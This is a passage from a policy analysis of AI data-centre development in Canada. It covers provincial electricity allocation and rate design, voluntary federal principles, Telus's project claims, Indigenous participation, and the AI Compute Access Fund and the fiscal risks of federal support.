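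The comparison with homes holds for annual electricity use but not for a cold January evening, when homes use far more than their average and a data centre uses about the same as always. In that respect, a data centre is easier to plan for than a new suburb. But it also needs power on windless nights, and most of the power BC Hydro has been buying comes from wind.

In May 2026 BC Hydro chose four wind projects with a combined capacity of 1,158 MW. CanREA, the renewable energy industry's association, puts their output at about 3,500 GWh a year in *British Columbia accelerates clean electricity growth with latest BC Hydro call* (2026). BC Hydro is offering data centres up to 400 MW in its current competition, which would come to 3,504 GWh a year if used continuously. Data centres could therefore use as much electricity as the four projects produce, although BC Hydro isn't buying the wind power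 specifically for them. The Government of British Columbia (2026) expects the projects to cost up to $4.3 billion and to start operating between 2032 and October 2033. Telus had planned to open its downtown Vancouver site in 2029, before any of them would be running.

In The Energy Mag's *British Columbia Opens 400MW Power Competition for AI Data Center Projects* (2026), Adrian Dix, the province's energy minister, compared the 400 MW to roughly 35 percent of the output of Site C, a new hydroelectric dam. That is about right for the dam's maximum power of around 1,100 MW. But water levels and demand keep a dam from running at its maximum all year, whereas a data centre can come close. BC Hydro has put Site C's annual output at about 5,100 GWh, so 400 MW of data centres could use more than two-thirds of it.

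### How one customer can raise everyone's bills

Most utilities spread their costs over all the electricity they sell. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year to supply 10,000 GWh, which works out at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 100 MW data centre then asks for another 876 GWh, and the utility can get it only from new wind farms and power lines, at 14 cents. The extra supply costs $123 million a year. If everyone pays the same rate, the new price is

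($1,000 million + $123 million) ÷ (10,000 GWh + 876 GWh) ≈ 10.3 cents per kilowatt-hour

A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $32 more annually because of the data centre. If the utility instead had spare power that cost 6 cents a kilowatt-hour to deliver, the average cost would fall to 9.7 cents and the household would save about $32. A province therefore has good reason to court data centres if it has surplus power, and to be selective if it would have to build more capacity.

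A separate rate deals with the problem by charging the data centre the full 14 cents, which leaves everyone else at 10. It works only while the data centre keeps paying. Suppose the utility also builds a $200-million power line for the site and plans to recover the money over 20 years, at $10 million a year before interest. If the owner shuts the site after five years, other customers could be left to pay the remaining $150 million. This is a real risk for AI data centres because some chip buyers are young companies and nobody knows how much computing customers will want in 2040. An upfront charge removes the risk because the developer pays for the line before the utility builds it.

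### British Columbia's contest

BC Hydro normally has to serve any customer who meets its conditions. In November 2025 the province changed the law so it could make exceptions for AI, data centres and hydrogen for export. The Government of British Columbia's *Industrial Electricity Allocation Framework* (2026) explains that these industries want a lot of power quickly and often bring the province fewer benefits than electrifying its older industries would. Data centres of 10 MW or more now have to compete for power, and BC Hydro has no duty to serve those that lose. Mines, sawmills, factories and liquefied natural gas plants don't have to compete.

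The province divided the 400 MW into 300 MW for AI and 100 MW for other data centres. ISED was looking for single-site projects of more than 100 MW, and three of those would exceed the AI share, so the province has room for only two over two years. The 400 MW is a maximum, and BC Hydro told applicants that it would decide how much to release after assessing supply and demand.

Bidders have to offer at least 10 percent more than the standard rate. They can improve their chances by offering a higher price or more "curtailment", which means cutting their use when the grid is short of power. Applicants who pass an initial check pay for a study of what it would take to connect them, and can then revise the price and curtailment they offered. The winners still have to go through the ordinary connection process, and BC Hydro doesn't guarantee them power.

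The 10 percent premium is unlikely to deter many developers. At a hypothetical 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW site's electricity would cost $61 million a year, and the premium would add $6 million. Its computing equipment, at Brookfield's prices, would cost $840 million a year if the owner replaced it every five years. Companies with budgets that large could afford to pay many times what a sawmill could for power, which is a good reason for the province to cap their share of the electricity instead of relying on price. Dix defended the contest by calling an unplanned first-come, first-served system "just chaos".

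The Government of British Columbia (2026) let well-advanced projects stay in the old process if they had signed an agreement for a detailed connection study or paid a design deposit. Telus probably got its 85 MW that way, since it announced the power in May and BC Hydro did not plan to name the winners of its contest until mid-September. The three sites needed about 65 MW more, which would presumably have to come from that contest or a later one. At an information session, someone pointed out that Bell and Telus had announced projects in the province totalling well over 400 MW and asked whether BC Hydro would treat them separately. The utility declined to discuss particular projects.

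BC Hydro's *Emerging industries connections* page gives mid-September 2026 as the target for notifying applicants, but no results appear to be public. The utility had said it might publish totals but would keep individual bids private.

### Ontario's higher rate

On November 30, 2026, Ontario announced legislation to create a separate electricity rate class for data centres. Freeman reported that the class would cover every data centre above 1 MW, including those already operating (*Ontario moving ahead with plan to charge AI data centres more*, 2026). The province's August draft would have exempted existing ones. Stephen Lecce, the energy minister, said data centres would pay more than families, small businesses and industries such as steel and cars.

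Ontario would also add surcharges for any new power plants and transmission lines that data centres need, according to The Canadian Press' *Ontario to charge data centres higher electricity rates* (2026). The province could collect these upfront, like the charge described above, or through higher monthly bills. Only an upfront charge would fully protect other customers if a data centre closed early.

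Part of the reason for a separate class is an Ontario charge called the Global Adjustment, which recovers the cost of contracts with power generators, regulated generation rates and conservation programmes. Most customers pay it on every kilowatt-hour they use. Large customers in a discount programme pay according to their share of demand in the five busiest hours of the year, so they can save a lot by using less in those hours.

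Suppose the charge has to raise $1 billion, and demand in the five hours is 10,000 MW. A data centre that draws 100 MW all year would owe 1 percent, or $10 million. If it switched to its own generators and took only 20 MW from the grid during those hours, it would owe about $2 million, and other customers would pay the remaining $8 million. The switch would cut its annual use of grid power by only 400 megawatt-hours, or less than 0.05 percent.

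Ontario's discount rewards customers for cutting back at peak demand, which saves the system money because the province has to build enough plants to meet that peak. In its August draft, the province proposed excluding new data centres from the programme, which would also remove one of their reasons to cut back. British Columbia, by contrast, has chosen to give credit for cutting back.

The Ontario Ministry of Energy and Mines estimated that data centres in the discount programme account for only 100 to 200 MW, but that applicants for new connections could add more than 10,000 MW. Many of these projects, like many of those in the 20 GW on ISED's national list, will never be built, but even a tenth of the proposed capacity would add at least five times the current load.

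Lecce would also be able to decide which data centres above 50 MW could connect if they began their applications on or after June 3, 2025, using criteria in a provincial "playbook". A project from the January call would almost certainly be large enough to need his approval. CP24's *New data centres will pay all energy costs, get no cash incentives* (2026) reported that Premier Doug Ford had ruled out provincial financial incentives for new data centres.

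### Quebec, Alberta and Saskatchewan

Quebec has been selective for longer. It charges data centres a higher rate only above 5 MW, according to *Ontario launches data centre playbook*, a comparison of the provinces by the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. A 2023 law also requires Hydro-Québec to get government authorization before serving new customers of 5 MW or more, so cabinet ministers would in effect decide whether a 100 MW project went ahead.

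Alberta has private power companies and a competitive market, so it has no provincial utility to hold a contest. In June 2025 the Alberta Electric System Operator, which runs the grid, set an interim limit of 1,200 MW on new connections for very large customers. Many developers plan to bypass the limit by burning natural gas on site. One example, reported in The Canadian Press' *Data centre capacity could soar to 20 GW in planned projects* (2026), is a complex near Olds with 1.4 GW of its own gas-fired generation.

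In August 2026, Saskatchewan made it compulsory for builders of new data centres to supply their own electricity. The province was considering more than 30 applications, Friesen (2026) reported in *Saskatchewan tells new data centres to bring their own power*. Saskatchewan also says it prefers partners that are Canadian-owned and headquartered in Canada, according to Blakes' *Shaping data centre development*. That should suit Bell, but its 900 MW expansion near Regina still needs a source of power.

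A data centre with its own power plant adds less to other customers' bills, but it may still add something. If it relies on the grid for backup when its turbines break down, the utility has to keep spare capacity for it and should charge it for that capacity. Pollution is the larger objection. At 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a 100 MW site running on gas all year would emit about 350,000 tonnes. The same site running on hydro power, at 0.02 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, would emit about 17,500 tonnes.

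In *Statement from Stephen Legault*, the campaign group Environmental Defence warned that Alberta's 30 proposed data centres could double the province's electricity demand and add at least 24 million tonnes of emissions a year. That assumes developers build all 30, which Solomon's office does not expect. A quarter of those emissions would still be about 6 million tonnes a year.

In November, Alberta also proposed keeping data centres at least 600 metres from homes and limiting building on farmland, with exceptions for some projects already under way (Friesen, 2026, *Alberta proposes new limits on where data centres can go*).

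### The federal principles of September 2026

On September 3, 2026, Solomon announced Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles. Under these principles, data centres should create lasting local benefits, avoid shifting electricity costs to Canadians, minimize water use and environmental harm, be open about their local effects, and have strategic value for the country (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Government of Canada launches Canada’s Responsible Data Centre Development Principles*, 2026).

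Twenty-three companies signed. They include the American cloud companies Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, the AI developers Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and OpenAI, and the telecom companies Bell and Telus. The other 14 mostly own data centres or sell computing: Beacon, BUZZ HPC, Cologix, Denvr Dataworks, Equinix, eStruxture, Hypertec, Micrologic, OVHcloud, Prologis, QScale, Sovereign Digital Infrastructure, ThinkOn and Urbacon.

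The companies' promises cover data centres they use as well as those they build, according to Hemmadi (2026), in *AI giants sign federal pledge that Canadian data centres will bring benefits*. An AI developer that signed has therefore made commitments about the data centres where it rents computing, even if another company runs them. Bell's tenants CoreWeave and Cerebras are not among the signatories.

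The principles have no legal force, according to CTV News' *Why federal guidelines for AI data centres are facing pushback*. Dru Jay, a critic quoted there, predicted "no consequences at all from the federal government" for a company that broke its word. BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework* noted the lack of binding definitions. Without them, a company could reasonably claim to have "minimized" its water use at almost any level.

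Google's *Supporting Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026) repeats a promise to pay its own way and protect other customers. Google can pay whatever a utility charges and offer to fund new generation, but whether households end up subsidizing it depends mostly on how the province designs its electricity rates. Ontario's proposed rate class would therefore do more to protect other customers than the signatures of all 23 companies.

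The principles don't automatically bind projects from the January call. Solomon announced them more than six months after the deadline, and ISED did not mention the call in the announcement. Telus signed them, making a voluntary promise that covers its Kamloops expansion. Westbank did not sign, and it has yet to name its new partners for the two Vancouver sites. The government could still make the principles legally binding by writing them into a loan or purchase agreement with a project. That would be sensible, since the government has little other leverage over how a data centre treats its neighbours.

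### What Telus promised British Columbia

Telus and Westbank said their three data centres would create about 1,000 construction jobs, 525 permanent jobs and $9 billion in economic activity, BetaKit reported in May. The companies made these claims before Telus left the Vancouver sites.

The job figures are believable but small for the power involved. For 150 MW, 525 permanent jobs is 3.5 per megawatt. If the sites ran at full power, they would use as much electricity per job as about 250 homes. Telus has not said how many of the jobs would be in Kamloops. At the same ratio, the 20 MW planned there would support about 70 jobs and use as much power as 17,500 homes, in a city of roughly 100,000 people.

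The $9 billion is harder to assess. In its news release, TELUS described it both as money injected into the Canadian economy and as economic value for British Columbia, but did not explain how it calculated the figure. At Brookfield's prices, buildings and equipment for 150 MW would cost about $8.4 billion, so the $9 billion may be largely the cost of the project. If so, most of it would leave the country, because about three-quarters of the cost is equipment and the GPUs were to come from Nvidia.

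Telus also said that waste heat from the two Vancouver sites would warm the equivalent of 150,000 homes. The idea is sound, since Vancouver already has underground pipes that carry hot water to buildings. Running 126 MW of computers all year would produce about 1,100 GWh of heat, or 7,400 kWh per home. That is a plausible amount for an apartment, but supplying it to 150,000 homes would require the pipes to capture nearly all the heat and residents to use as much of it in summer as in winter.

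In the same release, Telus said the heating systems would serve more than 50 million square feet of buildings, which is hard to reconcile with 150,000 homes. That would be about 333 square feet per home, smaller than many studio apartments. The 150,000 is best read as a measure of energy, and far fewer households would get the heat.

Telus promised to use 90 percent less water than traditional data centres. Many older sites cool themselves by evaporating water, which removes about 0.67 kilowatt-hours of heat per litre. A site that removed 876 GWh of heat a year this way would lose about 1.3 billion litres, enough to fill more than 500 Olympic swimming pools. Telus planned a closed loop instead, which recirculates the same water past the chips. A 90 percent saving is quite possible with that design, but Telus didn't state its baseline or how many litres it expected to use. Closed loops can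 also need more electricity, because fans or chillers have to remove the heat instead.

Hemmadi also reported a claim that the sites would mainly use recycled water, but Telus's release mentioned only "plans to incorporate" recycled water from BC Place. Westbank could keep both the heat recovery and the water plan with a new partner. Kamloops, the one host city where Telus is still building, has been promised the least, because Telus made neither claim about it specifically.

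### Objections and replies

Critics of the Vancouver sites pointed to the surrounding neighbourhoods. More than 30,000 people live in Mount Pleasant and tens of thousands live downtown. Westbank replied that both projects had gone through extensive public consultation, that they would displace no housing or farmland, and that it was using advanced soundproofing to minimize noise. It also promised to put art on the façades. The day after the announcement, Avi Lewis, the leader of the federal New Democratic Party, called for a pause on all new AI data centres until there were federal rules. He argued that the country should build affordable homes and public grocery stores first.

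Soundproofing and closed-loop cooling are reasonable answers to complaints about noise and water, but they don't address Lewis's question of whether the data centres should exist at all. They also do little to reduce the amount of electricity the data centres use.

Residents in Nanaimo, on Vancouver Island, started an online petition to stop a proposed data centre, according to National Post's *The federal government is getting into AI data centres* (2026). In April, the council of the rural municipality of Sherwood, near Regina, excluded the public from a meeting after repeated disruptions and then approved Bell's project. Eliot Ahdoot, president of Hypertec, told the newspaper that many common objections rest on outdated ideas about how data centres work. He said closed-loop cooling needs little new water and Canada's cold air provides a lot of free cooling. He is probably right about newer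 designs, though he has a commercial interest in selling data centres.

Kamloops has attracted less national attention than Vancouver. Telus is enlarging an existing data centre there, so neighbours face a smaller change than a new building would bring. The same questions about noise and power apply, and Telus has published much less about Kamloops than about the Vancouver sites.

Municipalities have power over these projects through zoning, as Telus and Westbank found in Vancouver. An ISED spokesperson told the National Post that planning decisions remain with municipal governments and that the federal government can share information and help coordinate. Mississauga and Oakville, both near Toronto, have passed temporary moratoriums. Ontario says data centres will have to make "substantial investments" in the places that host them, but it has not outlined a plan to let municipalities veto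 a project.

The disputes are hard to settle partly because the benefits and harms fall on different people. A start-up in Halifax can rent GPUs in a Vancouver data centre, while the centre's neighbours live with the fan noise. Property taxes, cheap heat or a community fund can partly compensate residents, but only if the developer commits to amounts that residents can check.

### What Indigenous participation can mean

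ISED said it would prefer proposals with Indigenous participation but let developers decide its form. A First Nation could own part of a data centre, receive a share of its revenue, lease land for it, or win contracts to build and maintain it. These arrangements are worth very different amounts. A construction contract ends when the building opens, while an owner earns money as long as the data centre is profitable and usually has a say in how it runs.

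Ownership also takes a lot of capital. A 100 MW building costs about $1.4 billion at Brookfield's prices. If lenders provide 70 percent, the owners need $420 million, and a First Nation would need $105 million for a quarter of the business. Few could raise that without a loan or a government guarantee. A share of revenue needs no money upfront but usually brings less control.

British Columbia has shown that ownership on this scale is possible in power generation. BC Hydro required First Nations to own at least 25 percent of the wind projects it chose in May, and they will own 51 percent of each of the four. It set no ownership minimum for companies that want to buy power for data centres, and benefits to First Nations counted for only 10 percent of the score. A First Nation could therefore own most of a wind farm but none of the data centre that uses its electricity. Telus named no Indigenous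 partner when it announced its three sites.

Participation is a business arrangement and doesn't replace the Crown's constitutional duty to consult. In *Haida Nation v. British Columbia* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a government must consult when it knows of a possible Aboriginal right or title and is considering a decision that could harm it. The stronger the claim and the more serious the potential harm, the more the government has to do, which can include changing the project. The government may ask a company to handle some of the work but remains responsible for the result. The duty generally doesn't give a First Nation a veto.

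Even if a developer gave one First Nation half ownership of a data centre, the province might still have to consult another First Nation whose river the site would draw water from. Much also depends on the type of project. A gas plant, a pipeline and a new transmission line in northern Alberta could greatly affect hunting or fishing rights, while computers in an existing Vancouver office building may have little effect on them.

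In December 2024, the investor Kevin O'Leary proposed Wonder Valley, a gas-powered data-centre complex of up to 7.5 GW in northwestern Alberta. That is 75 times ISED's threshold, though no public source appears to link the project to the January 2026 call. In January 2025, Chief Sheldon Sunshine of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected in an open letter to Premier Danielle Smith that the Nation had not been properly consulted about a project on its traditional territory, and raised concerns about water. The province's legal duty to consult depends on its own decisions, such as whether to grant a water licence, so a company can announce a project before any consultation has to begin. By the time consultation starts, the developer may have chosen the site, the fuel and the investors, leaving a First Nation much less to negotiate over.

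## Would these data centres be built without federal help?

Companies would almost certainly build some large AI data centres in Canada without federal help, since several are already doing so. It is much less certain that Canadian start-ups and researchers would get to use them. Building data centres and providing access to them call for different kinds of support, and money spent on one may do little for the other.

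### How strong is private demand?

Developers were interested in building data centres in Canada well before the January call. In mid-2025, 29 data-centre projects were seeking grid connections in Alberta, which had only 80 MW of data centres, Bisnow reported. The Canadian company eStruxture expected to open a 90 MW site in Calgary in 2026. HIVE Digital Technologies plans a 320 MW site near Toronto. HIVE's chief executive says that this site and another in New Brunswick give the company the land and power for about 130,000 GPUs, according to Blackridge Research's *HIVE Digital's BUZZ HPC Plans 320 MW AI Data Center Near Toronto*. HIVE has 5,500 running today. Bell is building near Regina, and Meta is building in Alberta. None of these companies has a publicly known federal MOU for its project.

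A company can also want federal help without needing it. Bell announced six data centres in British Columbia in May 2025, at an estimated cost of $300 million over three years, The Logic reported. That autumn, it was still asking governments to commit to buying compute from Canadian providers.

Companies that already rent out computing capacity say they can't keep up with demand. Telus sold all the capacity at its Rimouski site in less than six months and is adding more there, according to TelecomTV's *‘Sold out’ success leads Telus to ramp up its AI factory plans*. Simply Silicon, a Calgary builder, has a 12 MW data centre and demand for about 60 MW, its chief executive, Graeme Harrison, said at a webinar covered in *Push for sovereign AI in Canada masks the real issues* (Lowey, 2026). About half of that demand came from Canadian customers, and that half, roughly 30 MW, would fill the site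 two and a half times over.

Figures like Harrison's may overstate demand, because a customer who needs 5 MW may ask several operators for it. Prices are better evidence. Contrary Research, which studies technology companies for investors, found that rents for Nvidia's four-year-old H100 chip started rising in 2026, even though old chips normally get cheaper and much newer ones were available.

Strong demand doesn't guarantee that any particular project will go ahead. Telus left its two Vancouver sites despite having federal backing. If cost was the main reason, a federal loan might have kept it there, but a loan would not have addressed the protests. Harrison thinks local resistance is the bigger obstacle for the whole industry. He wants to limit people's legal power to stop projects, which would also help his own company.

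Ben Lobb, the Conservative critic for AI, also said after the Telus announcement in May that data centres "don't need government involvement or tax dollars" and called on the government to scrap laws and taxes that block projects, The Canadian Press reported. The evidence of private demand supports his view that the industry can manage without public money. His case for scrapping laws and taxes is weaker, at least for Telus, because the power supply and rezoning it still needed in Vancouver were provincial and municipal matters.

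### What federal support could change

If a project would go ahead anyway, a federal grant mostly moves money from taxpayers to the project's owners. Suppose the government gives ten projects $100 million each, and seven of them would have gone ahead without it. The government has spent $1 billion to get three extra data centres, or $333 million for each. In general,

cost per extra project = support per project ÷ share of projects that needed it

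The share is very hard to estimate from outside, because applicants have an obvious reason to exaggerate their need.

Support may still be worthwhile if it improves a project that would have gone ahead in some form. It could make construction start sooner, but only if a lack of money is causing the delay. A cheaper loan won't help a developer open earlier if it is waiting for a power line. An essay in Policy Options (2026), a public-policy magazine, argues that electricity, cooling, transmission and provincial co-operation will decide how much sovereign compute Canada gets.

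Federal money could also affect where data centres are built. Canada gains capacity if the money attracts a data centre that would otherwise have gone to Ohio, but not if it moves one from Alberta to Quebec. That move would still cut the data centre's emissions, because it would use hydro power instead of gas.

Federal help could have a larger effect on who owns the data centres, because lenders charge companies very different rates. *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares recent loans for AI hardware in the United States. A loan that relied on a contract with Meta cost 7 percent a year, while Fermi, a developer that borrowed against its turbines and other equipment, paid between 12.3 and 16.9 percent. On $1 billion, annual interest would be $70 million at the first rate and at least $123 million at Fermi's. The loans differ in other ways too, so having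 Meta as a customer doesn't explain the whole gap. But a Canadian operator whose customers are mostly small firms would probably pay something like Fermi's rate, and a federal guarantee could bring that closer to 7 percent. Without help, the operator might lose the site to a landlord with a large American tenant.

The government could also require an operator to reserve space for Canadian start-ups or researchers in return for support. This is probably the most useful change that support could bring about, since builders otherwise prefer larger customers.

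### Are Canadian users being crowded out?

In November 2026, Scott reported that smaller Canadian AI companies were struggling to get computing power, citing the former federal adviser Sean Mullin's "chicken-and-egg" account of start-up financing and Ali Asaria's remark that almost nobody had capacity to sell. This evidence comes from only a few people, and Asaria runs the kind of company that would benefit from a federal programme. Neither Asaria nor Mullin said how many start-ups had tried and failed to buy compute. Still, their account fits the rising rents for old chips and what start-ups elsewhere are doing. In September, the company behind an AI assistant called Instinct was in talks to raise $1 billion as it ran into limits on its computing capacity, according to The Information's *Why Compute Needs a Big Down Payment*. The shortage is therefore not limited to Canada, and a Canadian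 start-up can't easily escape it by renting from an American cloud company.

Large Canadian AI companies are in a better position than small ones. Stan (2026) noted in *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* that the federal government backed a $7-billion funding round at Cohere in October. A company that can raise that much can offer a builder a large deposit or a long contract, which a ten-person company usually can't.

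Few university laboratories could sign a ten-year lease, so academic researchers depend heavily on public machines. *Can Canada Compute*, a 2024 study by The Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, found that Canada had the least publicly available computing infrastructure in the G7, with half the potential performance of the next-lowest country, the United Kingdom. A new commercial data centre wouldn't change that ranking. The planned public supercomputer would do far more for academic research than the data centres in the January call, unless the government pays for researchers to use them.

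### Does Canada need more capacity of its own?

In *Data centres are the new critical infrastructure*, the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) argues for building AI data centres, which it compares to roads and bridges. It argues that a country is exposed if it can't run sensitive work, such as health care or defence systems, on computers it owns and governs. BCG thinks Canada has little chance of making its own chips but could be good at supplying the power, land and long-term investment that data centres need. BCG is a consultancy, and the telecom companies, utilities and pension funds it urges to invest are potential clients.

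BCG's numbers support a narrower conclusion than the one it draws. It estimates that Canada needs about 1.3 GW of AI data centres by 2030 to serve its own users, less than a quarter of the 5.5 GW in the analysis the federal government cited in June. Canada has 0.3 GW today, and BCG counts another 3.5 to 4 GW in existing plans. Developers could abandon more than two-thirds of those plans and still meet BCG's estimate of domestic need. If the 5.5 GW figure is right, they would have to build everything planned and at least another gigawatt.

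Exports account for most of the growth that BCG recommends. BCG estimates that Canada could sell between 1.7 and 6.7 GW of capacity to foreign customers, and the higher figure would require 4 GW more than developers have announced. It is hard to see why taxpayers should carry the risk of selling compute abroad, even if it may be a good business. The new capacity would also do little for a start-up in Toronto if foreign buyers took it. BCG estimates that existing plans need $80 billion to $110 billion of investment before any grid upgrades. It also acknowledges that data centres need few workers once they open, and that electricity used for computing is unavailable for housing or industry unless someone builds new generation.

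Lawrence Zhang, head of policy at the think tank ITIF's Canadian centre, argued in *Productivity, not flag waving, should drive Canada's digital strategy* (February 2026) that Canadian companies could already buy excellent cloud and AI services from global suppliers. Zhang sees demand as the real constraint, because many firms underinvest in digital tools and struggle to fit them into their work. If the government helps build sovereign capacity before those firms are ready to use it, Zhang argues, the new data centres will have too few customers.

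Zhang and Asaria seem to disagree because they are talking about different customers. An accounting firm that uses an AI system through a website doesn't need to rent GPUs, and its main difficulty may well be training its staff. Only about 12 percent of Canadian businesses use AI, according to national strategy figures cited in Naglie's (2026) memo for the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian policy institute. An AI developer like Transformer Lab needs the GPUs themselves. Zhang also wrote in February, before some of the evidence of tighter supply appeared. His argument is a good reason not to build far ahead of Canadian demand, but it doesn't address the needs of a developer that can't find capacity now.

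Naglie, a former adviser at Ontario's finance ministry, is less opposed to public spending on compute. He suggests asking of each measure, "Does this instrument build something Canada will still have when the funding ends?" A public supercomputer passes if people use it and the government budgets for new chips. Subsidizing demand can provide time, but Naglie warns that it tends to leave "a bill rather than an asset". He also wants federal purchasing to develop Canadian suppliers and spread expertise, not just guarantee income to established companies. A backstop for a large telecom company's data centre could fail Naglie's test because, although the building would remain in Canada, the company might have built it anyway.

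Some people in the industry think the money is too small to matter. Harrison said the $2.3 billion in the June strategy couldn't make much difference to infrastructure. Lowey also quoted Jaxson Khan, who runs the consultancy Aperture AI, as saying a closed Canadian system would take roughly $5 billion to $10 billion. At Brookfield's prices, $2.3 billion would buy and equip about 41 MW, and $10 billion about 180 MW. Guarantees could support much more capacity, because the government pays only if a guarantee is called.

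### The AI Compute Access Fund

The main federal programme for compute users is the AI Compute Access Fund, which the Government of Canada (2025) launched in March 2025 and has since expanded from $300 million to $1 billion. It supports companies with fewer than 500 employees that have revenue or have raised at least a Series A, usually the first large round of venture capital. They can claim for compute costs of $100,000 to $5 million.

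In the first phase, the fund covered up to 67 percent of the cost of Canadian compute and 50 percent of the cost of foreign compute. Under the rules announced in November 2026, it covers up to 80 percent if the provider meets the fund's definition of sovereign and up to 50 percent otherwise, according to BetaKit's report on the new phase. For an eligible purchase of $1 million at the full rates, the bill now divides as follows:

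| Provider | Government pays | Company pays |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Other | $500,000 | $500,000 |

At the old Canadian rate, the company would have paid about $333,000. It may also have to pay back some of the subsidy. According to ISED's *AI Compute Access Fund* page for the first phase, the department could make its contribution non-repayable, repayable, or repayable unless the company met certain milestones. If ISED keeps these terms, a company with a repayable contribution would get a loan rather than a discount.

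By late November 2026 the fund had awarded more than $118 million to 89 companies, an average of about $1.3 million each. The first 44 received $66 million in May, and the next 45 received more than $52 million in November. The first group worked in fields including health care, farming, finance and transport. Government of Canada (2026) gave earlier wildfire detection and faster drug discovery as examples of what their products could do. It is too early to tell how many of the products will succeed, or whether their developers would have bought less compute without the grants.

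The fund has been slow to award money. Applications for the first phase closed on July 31, 2025, so the companies named in November 2026 had waited almost 16 months. BetaKit reported that demand had far exceeded the original $300 million, but the government had awarded only about 40 percent of that amount. The next competition is open only to health and life sciences companies, which have until January 4, 2027 to apply, according to Telecompaper's *Canadian govt boosts investment in AI Compute Access Fund*.

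The fund also does more to lower the price of compute than to widen access to it. ISED required first-phase applicants to have an active compute contract before it would finalize their funding, and the new phase also requires an existing service agreement. A start-up that no provider will serve can't meet that condition. Some of those that can meet it would have bought the compute anyway, so this fund, too, pays for some projects that didn't need help.

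### When a discount becomes a higher price

A subsidy for users works best when providers can add capacity. Suppose an operator has one block of GPUs to rent for a year, and two start-ups can each afford $1 million for it. If the government covers 80 percent of the bill, each can bid up to $5 million and still pay only $1 million itself. The price could rise towards $5 million, and the operator would collect up to $4 million in public money while still serving only one start-up.

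If several operators could each add a similar block for $1 million, competition would keep the price near that level. Both start-ups would get what they needed for about $200,000 each.

Canada is closer to the first situation in the short run. An operator with spare power can add chips fairly quickly, but a new building takes years, and Telus doesn't expect to finish expanding Kamloops to 20 MW until the end of 2028. The fund is too small to affect the world price of GPU time, but it could affect the price at the few Canadian-owned providers that qualify for the 80 percent rate, because that market is much smaller.

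The new rates also let those providers charge much more before losing a subsidized customer. A company that spends $1 million at an American cloud provider pays $500,000 after the subsidy. It would pay the same $500,000 for identical service from a sovereign provider charging $2.5 million, and the government would pay $2 million instead of $500,000. Under the old rates, that provider could have charged only $1.5 million before costing the customer more than the American one. ISED could limit this by refusing claims well above the market price or by paying a fixed amount per GPU-hour.

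Some premium may be intentional. Evan Solomon said encouraging companies to use Canadian providers would help create "the demand that supports investment in infrastructure" under Canadian ownership. Higher prices give operators a reason to expand. But the fund is small compared with the cost of a large data centre. Its remaining $880 million or so could support $1.1 billion of purchases at the 80 percent rate. At a hypothetical and probably low price of $10 million per megawatt a year, that would pay for 22 MW for five years, or about a fifth of one site at the size ISED asked for in January.

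Support for builders has the opposite weakness. It can add capacity, but start-ups may wait years for it and then find that a larger customer has rented the space. A backstop or offtake agreement tied to start-ups' contracts could address both problems. In the meantime, the Access Fund can help companies that have already found a provider.

### What taxpayers could lose

When Solomon announced the Telus project in May, he said, "Of course there's financial risks when people are investing billions of dollars," according to The Canadian Press. He replied to critics that building always involves risk, that the prime minister had said Canada could not be risk averse, and that the country should be willing to bet on its own innovation, energy systems and workers. This is a reasonable case for investing in Canadian data centres, but it doesn't explain why taxpayers should share any losses when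 private investors are already interested. The government had not yet committed money to the Telus project, so any losses at that point would have fallen on the companies.

If demand for AI fell, the government could lose money on its loans as well as on any backstops, because the GPUs securing those loans would be worth less.

Chips are a risk even if demand holds up. At Brookfield's prices, replacing a 100 MW site's computing equipment every five years costs $840 million a year. If better chips made the equipment uncompetitive after three years, the annual cost would be $1.4 billion. Rising rents for H100s suggest that old chips can stay useful for longer than many people feared, but those rents depend on the current shortage.

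Private lenders are already cautious about AI chips losing their value. Cape Fear Advisors found that AI equipment loans for which the borrower itself was liable had terms of about four and a half to four and three-quarter years, so the lenders should get their money back while the chips still have some value. A ten-year federal guarantee would expose taxpayers to a period that these lenders avoid. The government could reduce that exposure by guaranteeing loans for the building, which lasts longer, and leaving the chips to private lenders.

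The third risk is paying companies that don't need help, and strong private demand makes this more likely. Harrison said that companies that had spent years lobbying for sovereign AI were now seeking money from the federal strategy. Their lobbying doesn't prove that they could manage without the money, but officials should expect requests both from companies that need it and from companies that don't, and will have trouble telling them apart.

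Charging for guarantees would help deter companies that don't need them. Suppose a guarantee cut a company's interest rate from 12 percent to 7 percent on a $1-billion loan, saving it $50 million a year, and the government charged $30 million a year for it. The company would still save $20 million a year. A company that could already borrow at 7 percent without the guarantee would have no reason to pay the fee. Over five years the government would collect $150 million, enough to cover losses of up to 15 percent of the loan.
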